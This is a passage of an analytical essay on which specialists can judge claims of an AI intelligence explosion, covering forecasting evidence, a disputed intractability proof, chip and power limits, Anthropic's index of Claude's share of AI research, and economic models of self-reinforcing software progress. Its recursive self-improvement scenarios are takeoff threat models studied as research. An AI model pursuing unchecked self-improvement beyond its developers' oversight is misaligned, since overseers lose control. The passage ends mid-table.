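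People can usually mentally simulate only about three causal factors and six steps at once, perhaps because working memory is small, whereas computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. Sotala's evidence that better simulation improves prediction comes from a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock organised. Its superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the rest. They had no special knowledge of most of the topics and probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. Sotala infers that a modest increase in what a forecaster can take into account might greatly improve accuracy.

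The tournament supports this less well than Sotala suggests. If the superforecasters did not consider many more factors than their competitors, they may have won by choosing and weighing factors better. A machine with a larger memory wouldn't automatically have that skill. Sotala also warns that human working memory is not like computer memory chips, and that adding chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory.

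Sotala's argument about pattern recognition is better supported, because machines could already outdo people at some of it when he wrote. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol with moves that professionals watching the match thought creative. Sotala adds that how predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists learned from theory what to measure. A machine that found cues people miss might similarly predict things that now seem impossible to predict, such as how individuals will behave.

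Sotala cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, in which the benefits of extra intelligence show no sign of levelling off near the top of the human range. About 1% of the general population hold a patent. Among people in the top 1% for ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of a group selected at one in 10,000. But these figures measure success in competition, where a small advantage in ability can bring a large advantage in results. This is even more true of tenure at a leading American university, which 0.4% of the lowest quarter and 3% of the highest got, because the number of posts is limited.

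Sotala's biological argument starts from the limits on the human brain. The width of the birth canal limits its size, its energy needs limit its number of cells, and nerve signals are slow and somewhat unreliable. These limits have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level that human biology allows. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans are already at a peak, but like Chalmers's point about evolution, it leaves open how hard each further step would be. Sotala concludes only that nobody can rule out AI developing significant abilities in a relatively short time.

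The same research also applies to the experts themselves, because people develop reliable judgement only where they get quick and clear feedback. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists among the good performers, and clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and behavioural researchers among the bad. Nobody has had any feedback on judgements about an intelligence explosion, so a cognitive scientist's hunch about one deserves no special trust, though the evidence behind the hunch may deserve it.

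### Whether a mind can take off alone

Many cognitive scientists reject the idea that intelligence happens only inside a head. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raised this objection in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his contribution to the symposium on Chalmers's paper. He argued that intelligence depends on a rich and constant exchange with the outside world through the senses and bodily action, so a program rewriting itself in a closed computer could not become superintelligent on its own. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the global brain.

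Sotala responds to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose argument is similar to Heylighen's. Hibbard held that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala agrees that learners need feedback but thinks they can get much of it from records. Serious chess players spend more time on published games than on live opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up and try to see what they missed. AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing itself, and a machine can study many games in parallel. Recorded conversations could serve the same purpose for social skills. Sotala concedes that a machine can simulate Go perfectly but not people, and that physics would probably need new experiments.

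The disagreement is therefore about how much new contact with the world AI research requires. Heylighen's argument holds for a mind that is cut off from everything, but a machine that designs AI need not be cut off. It could draw on what people have written, run each new design and measure how well it performs, which gives it a kind of action and feedback even without a body. His argument is a stronger reason to doubt that AI would improve quickly, because the machine would have to wait for its experiments to finish. How long they take depends largely on computing power, which engineers know more about than cognitive scientists do.

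### The claim that learning human cognition is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues raised a more sweeping objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claimed to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could handle large cases. The theorem concerns one way of creating such systems, learning from examples of human behaviour.

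The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. The engineer can draw samples from a distribution D, and each sample pairs a situation with a behaviour. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of appropriate ones, and n is the size of the problem. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are appropriate, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by the margin. The engineer doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as the chance of finding one isn't negligible. These requirements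 are very weak, so a proof that nobody can meet them efficiently would be a strong result.

The proof is meant to show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem known to be hard. In that problem, strings of bits are each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the goal is to determine which. Someone with a fast learning method could find out by running it and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. But the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If no such method exists, there is no fast way to learn human behaviour either.

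*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The informal argument takes D to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including one whose labels come from a code designed to be unbreakable. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the code. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

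Guerzhoy, at the University of Toronto, tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the task of classifying photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning this task is intractable too, yet a program was doing it successfully by 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

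The photographs are learnable because they have structure, and the successful program's design suited that structure. Specialists call a built-in preference for certain patterns an inductive bias. Human behaviour also has structure. For example, a person playing chess follows the rules of chess. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the structure of human behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias suits it. One could instead argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, but Guerzhoy answers that this is far from obvious. People have little working memory and often need pen and paper to carry out an algorithm, and if the training data include the written steps, the learning problem may become easier.

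In 2024 Neerlandistiek, a Dutch site for language scholars, reported on a talk by van Rooij and gave the theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The two sides disagree about those assumptions. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij's team that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. People may never find the right bias, but they can discover that only by trying, and the theorem in its present form gives no reason to expect them to fail.

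Even a repaired theorem would not rule out a machine that outperforms people, because the theorem concerns only programs that have to behave as people do. Human professionals had not expected AlphaGo's most admired moves, and a test of how well it imitated those professionals would have counted the moves as errors. The theorem also doesn't affect Chalmers's emulation argument, which involves copying the workings of a brain rather than learning from behaviour. A repaired version would matter for the narrower question of whether training on records of what people do could be enough to produce a machine that matches them in everything. Checking such a proof takes training in the theory of computation, and even extensive knowledge of human minds would not have revealed the gap in the original proof.

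### The 2025 letter to the European Commission

Scientists also argued about human-level AI in public. In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." In November, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published their open letter. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200. Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the council, also signed the letter.

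The signatories described themselves as experts in AI "and its societal impacts". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* called them AI scientists, and CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* called them AI researchers and scholars. These labels could describe a computer scientist, a psychologist or a lawyer who studies AI, so they give no reason to treat the letter as the verdict of cognitive science or any other single discipline.

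Much of the letter was about whose evidence the Commission should rely on. The Commission had disclosed that von der Leyen relied on remarks by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the letter's text in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, the signatories dismissed these remarks as marketing, "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They asked the Commission to look for impartial scientific evidence instead. The National (2025) reported that they also warned that depending on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate their companies.

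The signatories were right that people who sell AI have an interest in sounding optimistic, and outsiders should give their claims less weight for that reason. But those people can still be correct, and the head of an AI company may have seen systems that nobody outside it has. The demand for formal proof is also too strict. Engineers rarely have formal proof of their predictions, and the attempt by van Rooij and colleagues shows how hard it is to prove the sceptical case. Most importantly, von der Leyen's phrase has no agreed test. Unless she and her critics first agreed on what a machine had to do, they could look at the same one and both think they had been right. Their dispute is about what is possible and when, and someone could side with either of them without a view on whether machines would then improve themselves.

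### Whether knowledge of human minds transfers to trained machines

Most of what cognitive scientists know comes from studying people. Developers make today's AI models very differently, by adjusting billions of numbers until a network predicts text well or earns rewards. Sotala assumed that any superintelligence would depend at least partly on something like the mental representations of human experts, because he knew of no serious alternative account of expertise. He also cited a 2016 paper by Joshua Tenenbaum (one of the four people on Roko's list) and three colleagues as evidence that the models of that time were much more limited than human representations.

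Cognitive scientists disagree about how much current models resemble minds. Galit Yovel (2025), a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, argues that AI can serve as a model of the processes psychologists want to explain, because it produces human-like representations in both perception and thought. Psychologists have often relied on simplified laboratory tasks, and theories based on those tasks may not hold elsewhere. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that AI can help, because researchers can build models that solve the problems minds face in natural conditions and then work out how the models do it. Both works argue for a way of doing research, so neither settles how human-like any particular model is.

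Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest think this approach confuses a product with an explanation. They call AI systems decoys. They say people mistake predicting behaviour for explaining it, and performing a task for having the capacity that the task is supposed to measure. In an article from Radboud University, they compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them.

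This argument is mainly about whether we can learn about people from machines, but an outsider wants to know the reverse. Findings about human expertise are at least a rough guide to what trained models can become if Yovel is right about the resemblance, but a poor guide if van Rooij and Guest are right. Their view would weaken pessimistic conclusions drawn from those findings as much as it weakens Sotala's. Anyone who calls the models decoys needs a further reason to say they will fail at research, because being unlike a human researcher is not enough. As with Searle's objection, what matters is how well the models perform, just as sailors can rely on a good tide table whether or not it explains anything.

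The distinction between tasks and capacities, however, applies to machines as much as to people. A psychologist who tests a child's memory has to make sure the child didn't find the answer some other way, and psychologists have long experience designing controls for this. A model may do well on an exam because its training data contained similar questions, or because the wording reveals the answers. Researchers can check by rewording the questions, removing the clues or setting long, messy problems like those in real work. So when a company announces that its model can do the job of an AI researcher, a cognitive scientist is a good person to ask whether the test measured that ability. The people who build the models and their hardware are the ones to ask how much better the next model will be.

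## Which parts electrical engineers and computer scientists can judge

Several kinds of specialist build AI models and the machines that run them. Electrical engineers design chips, memory and power supplies. Computer scientists outside AI study algorithms, software and the limits of computation, while machine-learning researchers, many of them at universities, study how to train models. A much smaller group works at the few laboratories that build the largest models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Each group's work gives it evidence about different parts of the claim that AI will cause an intelligence explosion, though journalists may call any of these people "AI experts".

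| Group | What they observe at work | Questions it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineers | How fast chips improve, what they cost and how much power they need | Inputs, and the part of timing that depends on construction |
| Computer scientists outside AI | Which problems take too long to compute, and what slows down large software projects | Parts of extension and returns |
| Machine-learning researchers | How a model changes when they alter its design, size or training | Possibility, extension and some of returns |
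| Staff of the largest laboratories | How unreleased models perform, and how much they help to build the next ones | Returns, extension and near-term timing |

### Chips, memory and power

Electrical engineers can quantify the inputs to AI development. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts.

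Suppose an intelligence explosion needed ten more doublings of computing power at a site of that size, with chips no more efficient than today's. The site would draw about 970 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity output of the United States. If five of the ten doublings came from more efficient chips, it would draw about 30 gigawatts, the output of some 30 large nuclear reactors. An electrical engineer can judge how likely those five doublings are and how long it would take to connect that much power.

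Memory is a separate limit. A model is a very large set of numbers that the chips have to fetch from memory repeatedly as they work. A trillion numbers at one byte each take up a terabyte, and every running copy needs more memory for its current task. If the memory delivers the numbers too slowly, the chips sit idle, and doubling their arithmetic speed doesn't help.

Engineers can predict hardware progress only a few years ahead. Much of the optimism about hardware rests on Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. IEEE Spectrum's *This Machine Could Keep Moore's Law on Track* warns against treating this as a natural process like evolution or ageing. The next step depends on a new machine for printing finer patterns on silicon. The economist Quiggin (2012) recalled in *Singularity review repost*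 that Moore himself noted the industry's plans had never reached more than two or three generations ahead, or four to six years at two years a generation.

Kurzweil replies that a new kind of hardware will replace silicon when it reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. That could happen, but experience with existing chips gives engineers little basis for judging inventions that nobody has made. Engineers can also be too pessimistic. In Fortune's *Live Moira Gunn interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum* (2007), Moore said that barriers that look impossible to overcome keep disappearing as the industry gets closer to them. He had never believed that wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, would reach 300 millimetres across. In the 1970s they were three inches wide, so their area had grown about sixteenfold.

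### The engineers' magazine in 2008

The special report on the singularity that *IEEE Spectrum* ran in June 2008 may not be a good guide to what engineers think. Of the feature writers whom the editor, Glenn Zorpette, listed in his introduction, only Bill Arnold was a semiconductor researcher. The others included neuroscientists, a roboticist, an economist and a philosopher.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, Zorpette mainly ridiculed the hope that people now alive would escape death by copying their minds into computers. He accepted that a machine could eventually reproduce everything a brain does, including consciousness, but disputed the timing. He thought it was "a matter of time", though possibly centuries. Anyone who cites the magazine's issue as proof that engineers reject an intelligence explosion is conflating several claims.

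The magazine also asked prominent technologists, including Moore, for their opinions. "I am a skeptic," he said in the special report. He thought nothing of the kind was likely for a long time, then added, "And I don't know why I feel that way." The reason he then gave had nothing to do with transistors. He said that humans have more than intellect, since they can manipulate their fingers and other parts of their bodies, and he could not see machines closing that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than people. Moore knew more than almost anyone about the growth of computing power, but he didn't use that knowledge in his argument, and he was willing to suppose that machines could surpass human intellect, which an intelligence explosion requires.

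Later writers sometimes misstated Moore's view. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a page on its computer science site, attributes to Moore the argument that the singularity is unlikely ever to occur because the human brain is so complex. Moore himself made a weaker claim about timing and talked mostly about bodies. The magazine made a similar mistake with Bostrom. He complained that its chart of people's views labelled him a true believer who expected the singularity within 30 years, although it also quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

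Other people who built computers and chips disagreed with one another. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the chip company Cypress Semiconductor, compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life and said if it were there, we would have seen it by now. This is a poor argument against an event that its proponents expect in the future. Gordon Bell, who had led the design of many early minicomputers, basically supported the idea but had trouble seeing how one stage of exponential growth would lead to the next.

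Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, argued that exponential growth consumes exponential amounts of matter, energy and time, and that there are always limits. He is right, but we can't tell from his argument where the limits are, and he allowed that people might build machines more intelligent than humans quite quickly. To use his point against an intelligence explosion, someone would have to show that these inputs run out before machines have gone far beyond the human level.

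Moore was sceptical, but Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, was receptive. Four months after the special report, Rattner gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity" at a conference that dw2's *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) describes. HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009) reported his view that machines could ultimately match human intelligence. Both men knew Intel and its industry, so their knowledge of chips can't explain why they disagreed. Technologists still disagreed in 2017, when the magazine returned to the subject and asked people about computers as intelligent as humans. Crowder (2017) quotes one who thought that anyone without qualms wasn't paying attention, and another who had "No qualms at all".

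### Why hardware does not settle returns

Forecasts of when computers will match the brain's processing power leave out the software needed for intelligence. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computers and projected that hardware for roughly human-level performance would be available by 2010. The journalist John Horgan gave a similar estimate in the 2008 report. If a brain has a quadrillion synapses (the connections between its cells) and each handles ten signals a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade if the trend continued. Japan's K computer passed it in 2011, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person.

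The brain may do far more computing than estimated, as the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected, because it also computes at scales above and below the single cell. Another possible explanation is that the hardware was sufficient but the software was inadequate. Choosing between these explanations takes knowledge of brains and algorithms, which chip designers don't normally have.

The inputs question and the returns question also require different expertise. Suppose a laboratory doubles its computing power, and its researchers find a training method that gets the same result with a third of the computing. The laboratory can now do six times as much. An electrical engineer can say whether another doubling is feasible, but not whether researchers could find another threefold saving, or how many experiments that would take. If such savings kept coming, AI could improve for some time on existing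 chips. If each saving took many more experiments than the last, progress would slow even with plenty of computing power, and economists have models for that case.

Even with good returns, an intelligence explosion won't happen if chips or electricity run out early. An Anthropic essay of June 2026 set out three futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves or because chips and energy run short. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company thinks this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. But that is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential, as Kurzweil's dispute with Modis showed. An engineer's estimate of when supplies will tighten is better evidence than the shape of the curve. In the third future, as gentic.news summarises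 it, AI builds its own successors at a pace that depends on computing power. So even a laboratory that expects good returns would need engineers to estimate how fast the process could go.

### Engineers against philosophers

Roko, the commenter who called electrical engineering the wrong discipline in 2010, dismissed it too quickly. In 2015, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, published on the same website, made the opposite complaint. It describes running a reading group and listening to recorded talks by Bostrom, Kurzweil, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and others to find contrasting views. It concludes that "philosophical thinkers" had made the largest and most damaging mistakes, while de Grey and others who worked mainly on scientific or engineering problems had made far fewer.

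The author's main example was some people's argument that we could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict us. The author called this nonsense, because humans can reason about things they can't picture, as physicists do with the 11 dimensions of string theory. The author said a successful engineer would first ask how uncertain an estimate is, then build a model and test it. The author presented the study of asteroid impacts as the way to handle a large risk. Scientists identified what they didn't know, then built telescopes to find the orbits and test ranges to measure the damage.

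A commenter replied that the post itself relies on an analogy when it moves from asteroids to AI. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can't learn from experiments which hypotheses are worth testing, and that those who insist on experiments may neglect important questions that are hard to test. The author then narrowed the criticism, saying that thought experiments are useful for noticing confusion but are not evidence, and that Einstein's were right only because real experiments confirmed them. No experiment has yet confirmed string theory, so it is an awkward example for someone who holds this view.

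The evidence for the charge is thin. The author names a few speakers, does not count their errors, and puts an inventor, Kurzweil, alongside Bostrom. The comparison also unfairly favours the engineers. De Grey works on ageing, where researchers can try a treatment and see whether it fails. Nobody can yet test a superintelligence that way, so anyone who discusses one has to rely more on argument, whatever their training.

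Loeb (2015), a biomedical engineer, made a related complaint in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, blaming fears of the singularity on "industrialists and philosophers who don't actually work in neuroscience". Zorpette had earlier noted that the people who talked about uploading minds had usually made their names outside neuroscience and biology. Both criticised successful technologists as well as philosophers for making claims about brains without having studied them.

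Errors by experts on both sides suggest that engineers should check the figures and philosophers should check the reasoning. The philosopher David Thorstad mistook a rise in the research effort per doubling of chip capacity for a rise in the effort per unit, which an engineer used to working with rates might have caught. Rodgers treated the fact that an event had not happened yet as evidence that it never would, and Moore, by his own account, did not know why he was a sceptic. A philosopher would have caught Rodgers's mistake and asked Moore for a reason. Roko would have excluded the engineers, and the later author distrusted the philosophers.

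### What carries over from general computer science

Most computer scientists don't work on AI, but some of what they know applies to it. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of n switches, each on or off. There are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time. Making the computer more intelligent wouldn't help either, because there is no shortcut to find. A superintelligence would therefore still face problems it couldn't solve, and more computing power would do very little to speed up some kinds of progress.

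This does not show that the limit is near human ability. It also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, whereas people usually need a good answer to an ordinary case. For example, there is no known fast general method for finding the shortest route through a list of cities. With only 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion routes, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points by exploiting the structure of that case. Complexity theorists can state precisely the question of whether designing better AI is more like trying every switch or more like this case, but they cannot answer it from theory alone.

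Computer scientists can also put Thorstad's point about bottlenecks into exact form. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the result of speeding up only one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If AI does half of a research project four times as fast, the whole project goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

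Anthropic has already run into this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as the company's model Claude produced more code. A programmer will also know not to read too much into the 80%, because writing code is only part of developing software, and a program can contain more code without being more useful. The number of commits, the batches of changes that programmers save, has the same weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generates 2.6 million commits a week on the public part of the code-sharing site GitHub. This shows that people use the tool a great deal, but not how much their projects benefit.

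Knowledge of ordinary programs carries over less well. A programmer who writes a payroll system decides each rule and can trace an error to a line of code. Nobody writes the rules inside a trained model, so an expert on databases or operating systems has no special insight into whether the next model will be better. Experience with large software projects is most useful for judging the work around the model, such as testing, review and release. That work could still slow down a laboratory whose models write excellent code.

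### What machine-learning researchers and laboratories can measure

Machine-learning researchers can investigate the extension question directly. They can train the same design at several sizes, or change one part of it, and measure what happens. University researchers can rarely afford to train the largest models, so they usually have to wait for a company to release one. These experiments give good evidence about the next step but much less about distant ones. In the 2008 report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said a human-level machine would need a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He said building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred.

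The companies' staff don't have to wait, and they can watch the returns question being answered at work. They also have a financial interest in the answer, which is a reason to check what each figure measures. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

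Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Outsiders could not have learned any of this for themselves, because Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company says its own models made the ratings. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that it also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

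The rise from under 1% to 26% can't continue at that rate, because another 26-fold increase would take the share far above 100%. More importantly, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, found no sustained twofold acceleration. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that an advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news.

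Amdahl's law shows how both findings could be right. Making part of the work four times faster doubles the speed of the whole process only if that part used to take at least two-thirds of the time. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, their output can rise fourfold while progress quickens by much less. The staff may also have overestimated their gains, since they were judging themselves. For the returns question, the system card's finding matters more than the poll or the index, because an intelligence explosion requires faster progress, not just more output from researchers. The finding doesn't rule out an acceleration of less than twofold, or a larger one later.

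OpenAI's figures leave a similar gap. In September 2026, the company announced that it had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam, working from outside the company, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Both claims could be true, because a system's scores can pass a threshold and then level off, but an intelligence explosion would need them to keep rising.

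People's remaining contribution may be judging what to try next. Anthropic tested this by comparing its models' choices with those people had made during research sessions. Gentic.news reports that the best model's suggestion for the next step was better than the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing one step in a project someone has already set up is easier than deciding which project is worth doing and when to abandon it.

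In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested agents on whole projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

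Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of a machine's attempt at their own question. Laboratories have also released stronger models since. But outsiders designed this test, and the judges knew the subject well and did not rely on the company's own ratings. If agents can do the engineering but cannot yet produce research that specialists accept, AI could do a growing share of the work for some time before AI research itself speeds up much.

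## Which parts economists can judge

Some economists study how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, and whether each step takes more effort than the last. They are the natural people to ask about returns to research, yet neither SarahC nor Roko mentioned them in 2010. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the problem looked more like existing economics than like physics or computer science.

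### From reinvestment to the whole economy

Yudkowsky took the key issue to be "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms, then use the extra thinking they allow to make further improvements. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it keeps growing. The reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the others had reached 1.0006 by themselves, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. So whether a process sustains its own growth is a separate question from how fast it grows. An AI can benefit quickly from improving its own software, but if it needs new chip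 factories, it has to wait for them.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more computing, and even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieves little because the easy discoveries are gone. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth. In an "explosion", AI gets such high returns from reinvestment that it far outpaces everyone else. He argued for an explosion but had no formula for it. He asked all sides to state their assumptions about returns precisely enough for historical evidence to contradict them.

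The writer Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. People already build each new tool with the best existing ones. Vinding cites Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs its chips on computers that contain its chips. Each generation helps design the next, yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Even a million times as many software designers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy, which take the whole economy to supply.

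The Intel example shows that a feedback loop does not always cause runaway growth. But human engineers did much of the design work, and their number grew far more slowly than the power of the chips, so Intel is a poor guide to a company whose machines do all the research. Vinding's broader argument is right if AI can improve only with more chips and power stations. It is weaker if software can improve a long way on existing chips, a possibility that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines.

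### The simplest model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs. If A doubles, the same result takes half as much computing. In Jones's equation,

growth rate of A = θ × (research effort)<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

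Here θ is a constant, and λ measures how strongly effort raises output. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. β measures how fast improvements get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace of progress from the same effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so effort grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

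growth rate of A = c × A<sup>λ − β</sup>

where c is another constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller, and each doubling takes 2<sup>β − λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
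| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months | 20 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Together, the doublings take no more than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months, so A becomes infinite at that point.

This result for month 93 assumes that the same equation holds forever, so it is not a forecast. After 43 doublings, software would be nearly nine trillion times better and the next doubling would take less than a day, although training a new model can take months. The equation leaves out training time and any limit on how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore add a ceiling. They assume that returns fall with every doubling and reach zero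 when software is between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient than at the start. They admit that these limits involve a good deal of guesswork. With any ceiling, growth that accelerates at first must eventually slow down.

The constant c sets the pace, and λ − β determines whether the pace rises. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a more elaborate model. In that model, more productive researchers speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. An AI company can therefore have an impressive year whether λ − β is positive or negative.

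### Estimates of λ and β

The best-known evidence on returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They compared research effort in the United States with the country's productivity, meaning how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues report that from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Over the whole period, productivity grew about 2.5-fold and research effort nearly thirtyfold. Assuming λ is 1, Bloom's team estimated β at about 3.1. If AI software followed the same pattern and its first doubling took 12 months, the next would take more than four years.

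Ideas are getting "harder to find" whenever β is above zero, but growth can still accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ. Economists often work with the ratio r = λ/β, which has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. For the American economy, r is about 0.3. In the figures for computer chips, which Bloom's team also produced and Thorstad used against Bostrom, capacity grew so much faster than effort that r is about 5. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but r was above 1 only for chips.

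Erdil and colleagues also doubt that much can be concluded from data for the whole economy. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 yearly figures are about as useful as three independent ones for separating λ from β. The link between effort and productivity was not statistically significant. Anyone who accepts r ≈ 0.3 needs other grounds to believe that research drives productivity, which most people believe, and that Bloom's team counted the right research, which is less certain. Bloom's team dropped some cases because it could not tell which research to count. The falling price of light was one, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it.

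Software is closer to the point, and Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
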